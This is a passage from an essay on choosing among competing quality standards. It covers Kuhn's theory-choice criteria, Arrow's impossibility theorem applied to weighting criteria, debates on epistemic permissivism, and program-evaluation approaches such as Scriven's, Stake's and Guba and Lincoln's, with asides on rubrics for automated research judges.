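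The best reply to Norton is that the criteria do need a connection with truth, but that this connection does not fix their weights. Sankey takes roughly this position in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*. Sankey agrees that Kuhn gives the criteria no foundation, and proposes to supply one by treating methodological norms as reliable means of reaching the truth. But scientists still need judgement to decide which norms are relevant and how much each matters. There may be a set of weights that would lead to the truth most often, but scientists have to choose a theory without knowing those weights. Even hindsight may not reveal them, since the early Copernicans may have been "right for the wrong reasons", a charge that Crupi (2025) examines in *The Case of Early Copernicanism*.

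Norton's objection still applies to criteria that are supposed to lead to the truth. Evidence can show that such a criterion fails, and someone who then keeps using it can't defend it as a personal value. The objection has less force against criteria that people want for their own sake, such as vividness in an essay.

### Arrow's theorem

Okasha points out that "there is no algorithm for choosing theories" can mean two things. Kuhn meant that many rules are acceptable and nothing singles out one of them. The claim could also mean that no rule is acceptable, because every candidate breaks some minimal requirement. If Kuhn is right, scientists can look for further requirements that narrow the choice, or accept that rational people may use different rules, but neither response helps if no rule is acceptable.

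Okasha's argument for this more worrying possibility comes from the theory of voting. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked how a society could combine its members' rankings of several options into one overall ranking. Okasha puts criteria in the place of voters and theories in the place of options. Accuracy gives one ranking of the theories, simplicity gives another, and a rule has to combine them. Arrow's four conditions then become:

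- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule produces an overall ranking whatever the rankings on the separate criteria are.
- **Weak Pareto.** A theory that is better than another on every criterion ranks above it overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall order of two theories depends only on how each criterion ranks those two, and not on where a third theory stands.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No criterion is so powerful that a theory that does better on it always ranks higher overall.

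Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule that uses only rankings satisfies all four conditions. Majority rule shows how the trouble arises. Suppose three criteria rank three theories like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | T1 | T2 | T3 |
| Simplicity | T2 | T3 | T1 |
| Scope | T3 | T1 | T2 |

T1 beats T2 on accuracy and scope, T2 beats T3 on accuracy and simplicity, and T3 beats T1 on simplicity and scope. Each theory loses to another on two of the three criteria, so majority rule produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

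Other rules avoid the cycle by breaking one of the conditions. The Borda rule gives points for rank, for example 2 for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. All three theories then get 3 points. Now suppose that T1 and T3 swap places on simplicity, making the order there T2, T1, T3. T1 rises to 4 points and passes T2, which still has 3, although T1 and T2 are in the same order as before on every criterion. Their overall order therefore depends on the position of T3, which breaks the independence condition. Rizza (2014), in *Arrow's theorem and theory choice*, nevertheless favours using more of the information in the rankings, by considering whole orderings of three theories instead of splitting them into pairs.

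Another rule ranks theories by accuracy and uses the other criteria only to break ties. This rule satisfies every condition except non-dictatorship, and some empiricists might welcome it. Okasha's main objection is that real data contain errors. A theory with many adjustable parameters can fit those errors and then predict new observations badly, so a rule that always prefers the closer fit will often choose the wrong theory. The rule also needs an order for the remaining criteria, and it is unclear whether simplicity or scope should come first.

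With only two theories the problem disappears, because majority rule satisfies all four conditions. Most of Kuhn's examples have just two contenders, but climate scientists compare many models, and a journal or funding agency usually has far more than two submissions. Marcoci and Nguyen (2017) question the threat differently in *Scientific rationality by degrees*, arguing that it depends on treating scientific rationality as all or nothing.

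### Numerical scores

A ranking shows that T1 is more accurate than T2, but not whether the difference is small or large. Okasha prefers to solve the problem by giving the rule more information, an idea that the economist Amartya Sen developed for social choice. Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds if each voter's preferences have numerical strengths but nobody can compare one voter's numbers with another's. So besides measuring how much theories differ on each criterion, a rule for choosing theories needs some way to compare a gain in accuracy with a loss in simplicity.

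A limited comparison between criteria can be enough to combine them. Suppose that accuracy and scope are each measured from a natural zero, as length is, and are never negative. Scientists can then say that theory T1 has 10% less scope than theory T2 but is 15% more accurate, whatever units they use for each criterion. If they multiply the two scores, T1's total is 0.90 × 1.15 = 1.035 times T2's, so T1 ranks higher. If they give scope more influence by squaring it before multiplying, T1's total is only 0.90² × 1.15 ≈ 0.93 times T2's, so T2 ranks higher.

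Both rules meet the numerical versions of Arrow's conditions, and those conditions give no reason to prefer one to the other. The extra information removes the impossibility but brings back the disagreement that Kuhn described. Okasha likewise concludes that with numerical scores in general, "we escape Arrow's predicament only to enter Kuhn's".

Okasha gives two examples of rules that already work with numbers. Bayesians multiply a theory's prior probability, which is its plausibility before the evidence, by its likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the theory were true. Statisticians often choose between models of noisy data using the Akaike criterion, which subtracts the number of a model's adjustable parameters from the logarithm of its likelihood. An extra parameter is worth adding only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. Statisticians have arguments for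 a penalty of exactly 1 per parameter, so this narrow area may have a uniquely correct rule.

Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, doubts that most of science resembles such examples. In the 1940s biologists debated whether genes consist of protein or DNA, and neither theory had any parameters to count. One theory can be more fruitful than another, but it makes little sense to ask whether the difference in fruitfulness is twice that between two other theories. Stegenga adds that even measures of accuracy are partly conventional, since statisticians usually add up squared errors but could use fourth powers instead.

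The two examples also leave out most of Kuhn's criteria. A Bayesian could use simplicity and scope to set a theory's prior probability, but would need a rule for doing so. Stegenga argues that Arrow's theorem would apply to that rule.

Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, agrees that numbers are often unavailable but rejects Stegenga's claim that criteria must share a scale before anyone can compare them, because comparing percentage gains can be enough. This reply works only when every criterion has a suitable scale, and Kuhn's list probably mixes criteria that scientists can measure with others, such as fruitfulness, that they can only rank. *Is Theory Choice Using Epistemic Virtues Possible?* extends Arrow's theorem to any mixture of scales and concludes that avoiding the theorem's result would require implausibly fine distinctions between theories. Stegenga's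 doubts therefore seem justified for the full list of criteria.

### Fewer possible rankings

Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, rejects the condition of unrestricted domain. New data can change which theory fits best, but not which is simpler. If simplicity means having fewer adjustable parameters, a model with two will always be simpler than one with three. A rule for choosing between them doesn't need to cover the reverse order, because it can't occur.

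Restricting the rankings that criteria can produce greatly reduces the number of possible combinations. Three theories can be ranked in 13 ways, counting ties, so two criteria that could each produce any of these rankings would give 13 × 13 = 169 combinations. If the simplicity ranking is fixed, only 13 are left. In Morreau's simplified model of science, with seven theories and two criteria, at most 511 combinations are possible, compared with more than 2.2 billion in an unrestricted domain.

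Okasha admits overlooking this point but replies that the threat remains, because impossibility results also exist for many restricted sets of rankings. The economist John Weymark has shown that some rule does satisfy Arrow's other conditions in one special case, with two criteria, no ties and a fixed ranking on one criterion. But in any group of three theories, a single criterion decides the order of at least one pair, which is a milder form of the dictatorship that Arrow ruled out.

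Morreau's paper also contains its own impossibility result about neutral rules, which treat the same pattern of rankings in the same way whichever theories are involved. If a large collection of theories includes, for every possible pattern, some three theories that show it, then a neutral rule that uses only rankings must violate either weak Pareto or non-dictatorship. Morreau sees no need for physicists and ecologists to weigh simplicity in the same way, but thinks that similar cases within one field should probably be treated similarly.

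This result matters more for a rubric than for a scientist making a single choice. An organisation that applies one rubric to hundreds of papers normally intends it to be neutral, and that many papers could easily supply the variety the result requires. Limits on how any three particular papers can rank would not help the organisation much.

### Shared verbal grades

A committee can grade a proposal's originality as "high" or "insufficient" even if it can't measure originality. Gaertner and Wüthrich (2015), in *Evaluating Competing Theories via a Common Language of Qualitative Verdicts*, build a rule from such grades. A scientist gives each theory one of five grades on each criterion, from "very high" to "insufficient". Each grade is worth a number of points, and the theory with the largest total is chosen. The rule satisfies Arrow's conditions, reformulated for scores.

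The requirements for a grade can differ between criteria. "High" accuracy might mean that predictions match the data to a certain number of decimal places, and "high" simplicity that the main equation has an exact solution. But the same grade must count equally on every criterion. As Gaertner and Wüthrich put it, "sufficient means sufficient", and otherwise the criteria would not be comparable. They think this is possible because scientists judge theories against the needs of a particular project, though they admit that it is a complicated mental exercise.

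Their own example shows how much the result depends on the choice of grades. Anna and Peter agree that theory T1 is better than T2 on the first of three criteria and worse on the other two. Anna uses three grades, worth 3, 2 and 1 points, and Peter uses only "high" and "insufficient", worth 2 and 1.

| | T1 | T2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 | Tie |
| Peter | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 | T2 wins |

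The result also depends on the spacing of the points. If Anna's top grade were worth 4 points instead of 3, T1 would win 6 to 5. If it were worth 2.5, T2 would win 5 to 4.5. Her grades would be the same in all three cases, and the words "high", "sufficient" and "insufficient" don't indicate which spacing is correct.

In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) keeps the shared grades but drops the points. The paper sets out eight conditions similar to Arrow's and shows that infinitely many rules satisfy them when they use grades instead of rankings. Adding up points is one such rule, but the numbers are arbitrary and a single mistaken grade can change the total considerably. Boyer-Kassem therefore adds a ninth condition that limits the effect of mistakes. No rule satisfies it for every pair of theories. If it has to hold only for pairs on which the criteria pull in opposite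 directions, exactly one rule remains, Majority Judgment.

Majority Judgment gives each theory the median of its grades. Boyer-Kassem applies it to an imagined astronomer at the start of the seventeenth century.

| | Accuracy | Consistency | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | Good | Good | Fair |
| Copernicus | Good | Bad | Very Good |

Both theories have a median of Good, so the ranking depends on the grades on either side of it. Ptolemy's are Good and Fair, and Copernicus's are Very Good and Bad. Neither pair is better at both ends, so under the rule the theory whose grades are closer together wins, which is Ptolemy's. If simplicity counts double, each theory has four grades. The middle two are Good and Fair for Ptolemy, and Very Good and Good for Copernicus, so Copernicus wins.

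Even if Majority Judgment is the only acceptable way to combine grades, astronomers still have to choose how to weight the criteria, and they could reasonably choose different weights. Boyer-Kassem presents this as a precise version of Kuhn's thesis. The method also requires a shared scale, on which Good for simplicity is as good as Good for accuracy. Boyer-Kassem points out that scientists already give such grades when they review papers and grant applications. But reviewers can give these grades without having decided whether "good" means the same for each criterion.

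### What weights assume

A weight sets how much of one criterion an evaluator will give up for another. In the example of papers A and B, an evaluator who gave rigour a weight of 0.6 and originality 0.2 was willing to give up three points of originality for one point of rigour. This makes sense only if points on the two scales are comparable. Numerical scores avoid Arrow's theorem because they rely on this assumption, but scoring each criterion from 0 to 10 does not justify it.

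The assumption can fail without anyone noticing, whether the evaluator is a person or a language model. Suppose a judge gives nearly every paper between 6 and 8 for rigour but uses the whole scale for originality. Originality will then decide most of the rankings, even if the rubric weights both criteria equally. A statistical argument supports the rate at which the Akaike criterion trades fit against simplicity, but the designer of a rubric for essays or papers rarely has a comparable argument. The designer can at least stretch one of the scales, or change the spacing of its grades, and see whether the winners change.

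Comparing items in pairs avoids the need for scores but allows cycles. One of the pairwise formulas that Cao and colleagues fitted to judge models could rank the first of three responses above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. In a knockout contest between the three theories in the cycle above, T3 wins if T1 and T2 meet first, and T1 wins if T2 and T3 meet first. The order of the matches determines the winner, but the organiser would see no sign of this in the result.

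A designer who doesn't want to compare the criteria can also accept an incomplete ranking. Boyer-Kassem considers this reasonable for some decisions about teaching and funding. When the two leading theories excel on different criteria, a funder can leave them unranked and support both.

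## What makes a standard defensible

A multi-standard judge can't report a verdict for every possible standard. One standard could give all the weight to spelling, and no editor would want to know which of two papers wins by it. Kuhn argued that scientists can reasonably weigh the same criteria differently, but that leaves open how far the weights can differ and still be reasonable. The limit has to come from something other than the designer's own standard, because excluding every standard unlike it would produce a single-standard judge.

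### Pluralism, relativism and tolerance

Pluralism is the view that more than one standard can be right or reasonable, though not every standard is. Relativism is the view that standards are right only relative to a person or community, so none is better than another. If an evaluator counts only spelling, a pluralist can say that this is a bad standard, while a relativist can say only that it is bad by other people's standards and good by the evaluator's own.

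Tolerance is a way of treating people who disagree, and it is compatible with thinking they are wrong. An editor who is sure that a referee has misjudged a paper may still print the referee's dissent. Someone can also accept that several standards are reasonable but insist that an institution use only one, for instance so that a defendant's sentence doesn't depend on which judge hears the case.

In *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), the philosopher Paul Boghossian objects to relativism about justified belief. According to the relativist, nobody can truly say that some evidence justifies a belief, only that it does so under a certain system of rules. But the rules are also general claims about what justifies what, so the relativist must regard them as untrue too, and it is hard to see why anyone should follow rules they think are untrue. Adding "according to my rules" to every claim doesn't help,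 because that only reports what the rules imply, which someone who rejects the rules can accept.

The same problem arises for verdicts about quality. "Paper A wins if rigour has a weight of 0.6" is arithmetic, and both evaluators agree with it. A multi-standard judge reports statements of this kind, so an editor needs a further reason to take a weight of 0.6 seriously. Boghossian's objection does not count against pluralism, because pluralists hold that some standards really are reasonable and others are not. The objection is also weaker against relativism about qualities such as an essay's vividness, where it is less clear that there is anything to get right beyond readers' responses.

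### Does evidence support only one conclusion?

Some philosophers think that even pluralism is too generous, at least about belief. Uniqueness is the thesis that a body of evidence supports at most one rational attitude towards a proposition, be it belief, disbelief or a certain degree of confidence. Permissivism denies this. Jackson and LaFore give an example in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*. Palaeobiologists with the same evidence disagree about whether the plates and spikes on the back of Stegosaurus regulated its temperature, defended it or helped members of the species recognise one another, and none of them seems irrational.

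A defender of uniqueness could reply that no two people have quite the same evidence. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, answers that the evidence about dinosaurs is in books and papers that all the experts can read. If their other experiences also counted as evidence about dinosaurs, even knowing the layout of grocery stores in Ohio might be relevant, and nobody could say that a palaeontologist has more relevant evidence than a philosopher.

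The best-known argument for uniqueness comes from Roger White's *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). Suppose the evidence in a trial permits a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he isn't, and that there are two pills, each of which causes one of these beliefs. A juror who took a pill at random would be certain to end up with a belief the evidence permits, and would seem as likely to be right as a juror who studied the evidence. Since studying the evidence is obviously better, White concludes that the evidence can't permit both beliefs. According to Ye (2019), the argument implies that someone who knows both beliefs are rational has only arbitrary grounds for keeping one, such as a coin toss or sleeping better with that belief, so the rational response seems to be to suspend judgement.

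Schoenfield replies that people use epistemic standards to form beliefs from evidence, and that they expect their own standards to lead them to the truth. A juror who took a pill would risk ending up with a belief that conflicts with their standards, or with new standards that they now consider less reliable. By their current standards, they do better to study the evidence. They can't justify those standards without relying on them, but the same is true of someone who thinks that only one set of standards is rational.

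Jackson and LaFore use this reply to answer a related worry, that permissivism would let people switch between beliefs whenever they liked. The evidence alone may permit two conclusions, but a person's standards rule out one of them. Similarly, an evaluator's weights leave only one verdict open on papers A and B, and an evaluator who changed the weights to suit each paper would not be applying a standard.

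*A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* raises a harder difficulty. Permissivists think that only some evidence permits several conclusions, so they must explain which evidence does, and the paper argues that they have no satisfying explanation. A designer similarly has to explain why, for example, a judge should show several verdicts on a paper's importance but only one on its algebra. Schoenfield would answer that general principles of reasoning settle some cases but are not precise enough to settle others. That is plausible for algebra, but it gives little help with cases that fall between algebra and importance.

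### Believing truths and avoiding errors

Another defence of permissivism starts from William James's remark that belief has two goals, to believe truths and to avoid errors. Believing everything would achieve the first and believing nothing the second, so people have to balance the two. Horowitz's *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"* adapts an example from Thomas Kelly in which two people agree that the evidence favours the Democrat in an election. One cares more about believing truths and is 70% confident that the Democrat will win, while the other cares more about avoiding errors and is 60% confident. Kelly finds this defence plausible, without fully endorsing it, and is inclined to call both people reasonable given their goals.

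Horowitz argues that this fails for degrees of confidence, whose accuracy philosophers measure with scoring rules. One common rule gives a confidence of x a penalty of (1 − x)² if the proposition is true and x² if it is false. For someone who considers the proposition 65% likely, the expected penalty is 0.65(1 − x)² + 0.35x², which is smallest when x = 0.65. The other rules that philosophers in this field commonly accept penalise large errors more or less heavily, but they have their minimum at the same point. Under a rule with its minimum elsewhere, people would expect to become more accurate by changing their confidence without any new evidence. The balance between the two goals therefore doesn't affect how confident someone should be. If one person is at 70% and another at 60%, the difference has to come from something else, such as what they thought before they saw the evidence.

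Two referees can agree on how likely a paper is to be sound and still disagree about whether to accept it. Suppose a referee gains 1 point for accepting a sound paper, loses c points for accepting an unsound one, and gets nothing for rejecting a paper. If the paper has probability p of being sound, accepting it is worth p − c(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c). A referee with c = 1 accepts any paper that is more than 50% likely to be sound, while a referee with c = 3 requires more than 75%. If both think a paper is 60% likely to be sound, the first accepts it and the second rejects it. It therefore makes sense for a judge to show how its verdict depends on the penalty for accepting an unsound paper, but not to let users choose the probability.

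Uniqueness would also allow different standards of quality, because a verdict on a paper depends on what people want from research as well as on what they believe about the paper. Horowitz contrasts the election case with that of two people in a diner, one who prefers salty snacks and one who prefers sweet. They should order different things, and each can see that the other has chosen well. The two evaluators of papers A and B are like the diners if they want different things from research, but like the two people discussing the election if both want only the paper that is more likely to be true.

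### Is "good research" an essentially contested concept?

People who disagree about whether a word applies usually agree on what would settle the matter. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) gives the example of someone who denies that a picture is an oil painting. That person may argue that the artist used tempera, and both sides know what these terms mean. But they may not agree on what would make the picture a work of art. Gallie called a concept essentially contested if people keep disputing its proper use, no general rule can settle the dispute, and the dispute is still worth having. He set out seven conditions for such concepts, and "good research" meets some more fully than others.

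| Gallie's condition | "Good research" |
|---|---|
| The concept expresses approval of an achievement | Yes |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes, including rigour, originality and significance |
| People can describe it differently by ranking the parts differently | Yes, as with papers A and B |
| Its meaning can change as circumstances change | Yes, since new methods bring new requirements |
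| Each side knows that others dispute its use | Often, though some referees have only met their own field's standard |
| All sides trace their use to a shared exemplar | Within some fields, but hardly across all research |
| Competition between the uses helps to develop the exemplar's achievement | Possible, but hard to show |

"Good research" has the most trouble meeting Gallie's requirement of a shared exemplar, which he needed to distinguish a dispute about one concept from a confusion between two. Two physicists can both claim to be continuing Newton's work, but a physicist and an ethnographer, who studies a community by living in it, may admire entirely different books. "Good physics" and "good ethnography" fit Gallie's conditions better than "good research" does, so a judge that covers many fields may be combining several concepts under one word.

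Even if a dispute fit Gallie's conditions perfectly, that would not make every side's standard defensible, because the conditions explain only why such a dispute lasts and why it can be worthwhile.

### What limits the range

The philosopher Helen Longino looks for a limit in how communities handle criticism. The data never fully determine a theory, because scientists need background assumptions to decide what the data are evidence for. Longino (1996), in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, sets four conditions that stop these assumptions from being mere personal preference:

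1. The community has recognised forums for criticising evidence, methods and assumptions.
2. Its members change their beliefs over time in response to criticism.
3. They share public standards that critics can appeal to, and these standards are themselves open to criticism.
4. Intellectual authority is equal, so that agreement doesn't come from power or from excluding people. This doesn't give everyone the same authority on every question, whatever their training or record.

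Longino then questions the special status of Kuhn's criteria by comparing them with a list she finds in the work of feminist scientists and critics of science. Both lists include empirical adequacy, which Kuhn called accuracy. The second list adds novelty, equal standing for different kinds of things, explanations in which causes act on one another, usefulness for human needs, and research that doesn't depend on rare expertise or expensive equipment.

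Longino's example of a conflict between the lists is the household in economics. A model that treats the household as one decision-maker is simple, but it assumes that everyone in it shares the interests of its head. A model with several members is more complicated and reveals inequalities between them. If both models fit the data equally well, simplicity can rule out the second only if simple theories are more likely to be true, and Longino sees no reason to believe this unless we already believe that the world is simple.

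Longino argues that people have to defend a criterion by showing that it serves the aims of their inquiry, and that valuing novelty doesn't entitle anyone to ignore the data. She calls her view "pluralist rather than anarchist" because each community needs its own standards but must be ready to revise them after contact with other communities and with the world. She admits that her conditions are idealistic. They are also hard to check from outside, since a community can hold many discussions without ever changing its mind.

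In *The Value of Cognitive Values* (2013), Heather Douglas distinguishes more firmly between minimal criteria that every theory must meet and desirable extras. A theory that contradicts itself or conflicts with the evidence it is supposed to explain has failed, whatever its other merits. Simplicity and broad scope make a theory easier or more rewarding to work with, but a theory that lacks them may still be true. In a rubric, the minimal criteria would be thresholds, and only the extras would have weights that evaluators can reasonably dispute. Applying the distinction still takes judgement, because scientists often keep a promising theory that conflicts with a few observations.

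In *Is Water H2O?* (2012), Hasok Chang argues for maintaining several systems of practice. A system of practice is a coherent set of activities with its own aims, and it includes methods and standards as well as theories. In his view, having several spreads the risk, which was also Kuhn's reason for welcoming disagreement. It also serves aims that no single system can serve at once and lets each system borrow from its rivals. Chang argues that chemists abandoned the phlogiston theory of combustion too early and lost useful questions and ideas with it, though nobody can rerun the history of chemistry to check this. He considers relativism idle and distinguishes pluralism from it, because a pluralist has to judge which systems are worth developing.

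### A simulation of scientists who copy success

A computer model can rerun history in a very simplified world. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) reports 2,301 simulations in which artificial scientists sampled an environment with patches of regularity surrounded by noise. Each scientist's theory was a small neural network trained on the collected data. The scientists shared data and copied parts of one another's networks, and the researchers varied how strongly the scientists preferred to copy theories that seemed successful. A theory's perceived success was its fit to the data the scientists had collected, while its actual success was its fit to the underlying environment, which only the researchers could see.

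The simulated scientists overestimated their theories even when they copied nobody, and more so in more complex environments. A strong preference for copying successful theories reduced the median error of the worst quarter of theories from 168.0 to 114.3. It raised the median error of the best quarter from 67.7 to 87.5, even though this comparison used communities that were good at recognising better theories. Scientists who copied success also made more similar predictions, so they explored fewer alternatives. A search for the settings that maximised perceived success led to settings that ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success and the 32nd for actual success.

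This result supports keeping several theories, but it supports using several standards only indirectly, because every simulated scientist judged theories by the same standard, how well they fit the data. The closest parallel is a field where everyone follows one imperfect measure of quality. Louis and Dubova suggest that copying success suits problems where avoiding failures matters most, but does harm where progress depends on the few best ideas. It would therefore suit a safety check but harm a fund for daring research.

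Louis and Dubova warn that "unbounded pluralism is deeply impractical", because a community that pursues every possible theory would make little progress on any. They suggest selecting among families of theories while preserving variety within each family. They also caution that the results depend on the environment and the scientists' abilities, and that the effects of mixing copying strategies are unknown because all the scientists in a given run followed the same one.

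### Five tests and three hard cases

None of these philosophers was writing about rubrics, but their arguments supply five tests for a standard:

- It rejects work that contradicts itself or its own evidence, as Douglas and Longino require.
- Its criteria serve aims that its users can state. Longino asks this of every criterion, and Boghossian's objection shows why "it's our standard" isn't enough.
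- It has faced critics who hold other standards, and its users have changed it when the critics were right. This comes from Longino's conditions.
- Its users apply it in the same way to every item, including work they dislike. Schoenfield's reply to White depends on people having stable standards of this kind.
- Work done under it achieves something that other standards would miss, which is Chang's reason for keeping a system alive.

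The easiest case is a reviewer who rewards brevity alone. This standard is consistent, since anyone can count words, but it fails the other tests. It would rank a one-line falsehood above a careful proof, and a blank page above both. Brevity saves readers time, but only if the text is worth reading. Rewarding it would therefore be defensible as a secondary criterion, such as when choosing between two sound papers. Checking agreement with reference labels would not reliably expose the problem, since weights that penalised length succeeded on RM-Bench.

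The second reviewer demands preregistration of an ethnography. Researchers preregister a study by recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data, so that they can't present a pattern they happened to find as a prediction they tested. Ethnographers often discover their questions during fieldwork and don't claim to have tested a prediction. Preregistration wouldn't serve its purpose in such a study, and Douglas's minimal criteria don't include it. Chang's argument also counts against the demand, because imposing one system's rule on another could destroy what the second system does well.

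Longino's conditions don't allow a majority to impose the requirement on ethnographers by outvoting them, but they also don't allow ethnographers to dismiss the reviewer as an outsider. The worry about selective reporting applies to field notes as much as to experiments, and ethnographers owe the reviewer a reply. They might agree to keep a dated record of how their questions changed. So the requirement is indefensible as a condition of acceptance, although the criticism behind it is legitimate.

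The third reviewer ranks originality above replication (repeating a study to see whether its result holds). If this reviewer accepts original claims that later studies have refuted, the standard fails Douglas's minimal criteria, and Longino's defence of novelty doesn't change that. But the reviewer may only prefer a sound new study to a sound repetition of an old one. Douglas would treat that as a choice between qualities beyond the minimal criteria. The preference also serves a clear aim, because research that only repeated old studies would discover nothing new.

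Some of these tests apply to one person's standard and others to a whole community. This reviewer could pass Schoenfield's test, which is whether an individual has a reasonable standard and follows it. Chang's case for pluralism depends on what other people do. A preference for originality is harmless, and probably useful, as long as enough reviewers reward replication. If every reviewer shared it, few scientists would repeat studies, and the field could fill with results that fit the data their authors happened to collect, much like the simulated theories that seemed successful and were not. An automated judge that reviews every submission to a conference has the influence of the whole panel, so a standard that is defensible for one reviewer among many may not be defensible as the judge's only standard.

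## How evaluators, examiners and review panels have handled contested criteria

Professional evaluators have to reach conclusions even when nobody has settled which standards are defensible. A school board wants to know by spring whether to renew a programme, and an examiner has essays to grade. Evaluators have developed several methods for choosing whose criteria to use, and researchers have studied what examiners and funding panel members do when they want different things.

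Suppose a school district replaces its nine-year-olds' daily hour of free reading with scripted lessons. Two years later, their reading scores have risen, most among children who had been far behind. But the children borrow a third fewer library books, and many teachers dislike the scripts. The district must now choose between keeping the lessons and paying for individual tutoring, which a neighbouring district uses. Evaluators would approach this choice differently depending on where they think criteria come from.

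### Merit as something to find out

Michael Scriven, in *The Unruly Logic of Evaluation*, argues that an evaluator can find out how good something really is, much as a scientist or journalist finds out what is true. His logic of evaluation, which Johnson and Dick (2012), in *Evaluation in Instructional Design*, take from a work of 1980, has four steps:

1. Choose the criteria of merit.
2. Set the level of performance that each criterion requires.
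3. Measure the actual performance.
4. Combine the results into an overall judgement.

Scriven thinks that most criteria are not matters of personal taste. Anyone who knows apples knows that worms and bruises make an apple worse. It is harder to say what makes a good clinic, but only because that takes specialist knowledge of the equipment a clinic needs, and the equipment changes as medicine does.

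Scriven also rejects the common practice of judging a programme by whether it met its goals. Magazines that test products compare them with what users need, not with what the makers intended. A programme may reach its goals only because its managers set them too low, or miss ambitious goals and still do a great deal of good. In the school district, Scriven would therefore ask what nine-year-olds need from their reading lessons, whatever target the district had set. The evaluator might arrive at these grades:

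| | Reading skill | Interest in reading | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted lessons | A | D | B |
| Tutoring | B | B | C |

Scriven calls such a display a profile. It shows strengths and weaknesses without requiring the evaluator to assign weights to the criteria, and he considers such weights extremely difficult to justify. Anyone who gives one criterion double weight has to explain why it isn't 50% more important, or three times as important.

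A profile isn't enough when the district can afford only one scheme. With 4 points for an A and 1 for a D, both schemes total 8. The lessons win 12 to 11 if reading skill counts double, and tutoring wins 11 to 9 if interest does. Scriven says that evaluators in this position usually take the weights from the people who will use the programme. That works if the users agree, but here the parents of struggling and keen readers probably won't.

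Thresholds, which Scriven calls bars, can settle some cases without weighting the criteria. If the district insists on at least a C for interest in reading, the scripted lessons fail however much the scores have risen. Scriven also describes a rare high bar that guarantees success to anyone who clears it on one criterion. A university that applied it to Einstein would hire him for his research, no matter how he taught.

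Stake, Migotsky and colleagues (1997), in *The evolving syntheses of program value*, reject the basic premise of this logic. They argue that valuing a programme is part of perceiving it, not a later step. They also doubt that rules for the final step reduce bias, since bias can enter through the statement of needs, the required levels and the weights. In the district, somebody had to decide that interest in reading was a criterion and that library loans were a fair way to measure it.

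One reply is that bias in a written criterion is at least visible, because, as King points out in *Criteria and standards*, people can identify the exact part of the argument they disagree with. Scriven adds that a group with varied political and ethical views may still reach trustworthy conclusions even if individuals are biased. Both replies defend explicit criteria well, but they are weaker defences of the weights, because people can see exactly where they disagree about a weight and still have no way to settle it.

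### Starting from what people care about

Robert Stake, an education researcher at the University of Illinois, thought that evaluators paid too much attention to plans and too little to what happened in classrooms. In *Program Evaluation, Particularly Responsive Evaluation* (1975), he proposed that evaluators study a programme's activities more than its intentions, answer the questions its audiences have, and refer in their reports to the different values by which people judge the programme a success or a failure.

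A responsive evaluator would spend weeks in the district's schools and ask teachers, parents and officials what worried them. If they argued mostly about the script, it would become a focus of the study, even if the district had asked only about test scores. The report might describe one lesson in detail and include both a mother's relief that her son can read and his teacher's complaint that he never picks up a book. Later evaluators kept this approach. Abma (2005), for example, takes criteria from managers, practitioners and the people a programme is meant to help, as well as from policymakers' goals.

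A district that commissioned such a report because its people disagreed might feel that the report described the disagreement well without resolving it. Ernest House, an evaluation theorist who admired Stake's work, had the deeper worry that if all evaluative claims are subjective, as Stake held, the evaluator's choice of whose views to feature looks arbitrary.

Stake thought readers who know a programme can often draw better conclusions from a rich description than a visiting evaluator can draw for them. In the 1997 paper, Stake and colleagues also describe how evaluators can check their own judgement by inviting demanding criticism of each interpretation as it emerges and examining the programme through several competing frameworks in turn, including parts of Scriven's. This should catch careless or one-sided readings, but it doesn't settle which framework should prevail if they still conflict.

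In *Fourth Generation Evaluation* (1989), Egon Guba and Yvonna Lincoln proposed that evaluators act as negotiators. They wrote that earlier generations of evaluators had measured, described and judged, and had served the managers who paid for evaluations better than anyone else. They also believed that people construct their own realities, and that an evaluator therefore has no independent fact about a programme's merit to discover.

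Their method starts with one person's view of the programme. The evaluator interviews a second person, who gives their own view and responds to the first person's. The evaluator keeps interviewing people like this until few new ideas appear. Each group of stakeholders also sees the other groups' claims and concerns. The evaluator collects information about whatever the groups still disagree on, and representatives of each group try to negotiate a settlement.

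In the district, a teacher who finds the script insulting would hear from a parent whose daughter learned to read with it, and the teacher would tell the parent about the library books. They might agree to keep the script for children who are behind and restore free reading for the rest. Neither side had proposed this at the start, and neither would have to weigh the criteria as the other did.

But if no construction is truer than another, the evaluator seems unable to say that a group is wrong. Guba and Lincoln answer that some constructions are better informed and more sophisticated than others, and that people should revise those that turn out to be ignorant or inconsistent. This deals with a group that insists the scores fell, but not with well-informed parents of strong readers who consistently maintain that struggling readers deserve no extra help.

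### Reaching a conclusion by deliberation

House and the philosopher Kenneth Howe wanted to keep Guba and Lincoln's concern for excluded groups without giving up on right answers. In *Values in Evaluation and Social Research* (1999), they argue that people can support value claims with better or worse reasons, and that most evaluative statements mix facts and values so thoroughly that the two can't be separated. They think evaluators should include everyone with a relevant interest, let them talk long enough to work out their interests, and then subject all claims to reasoned discussion before reaching a conclusion.

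House and Howe would first look for people whose views the district had missed. Parents who speak little English may not have answered its survey, so the evaluator might hire interpreters and meet them without school officials in the room. In the later discussions, sincere belief would not be enough to support a claim. If a teacher blamed the script for the drop in library loans, but the library had cut its opening hours, the evaluator would say so. The group might conclude that the lessons should continue for children who are behind, because the district's duty to teach every child to read comes before giving any child more choice. People who disagreed with that priority could then challenge the reason given for it.

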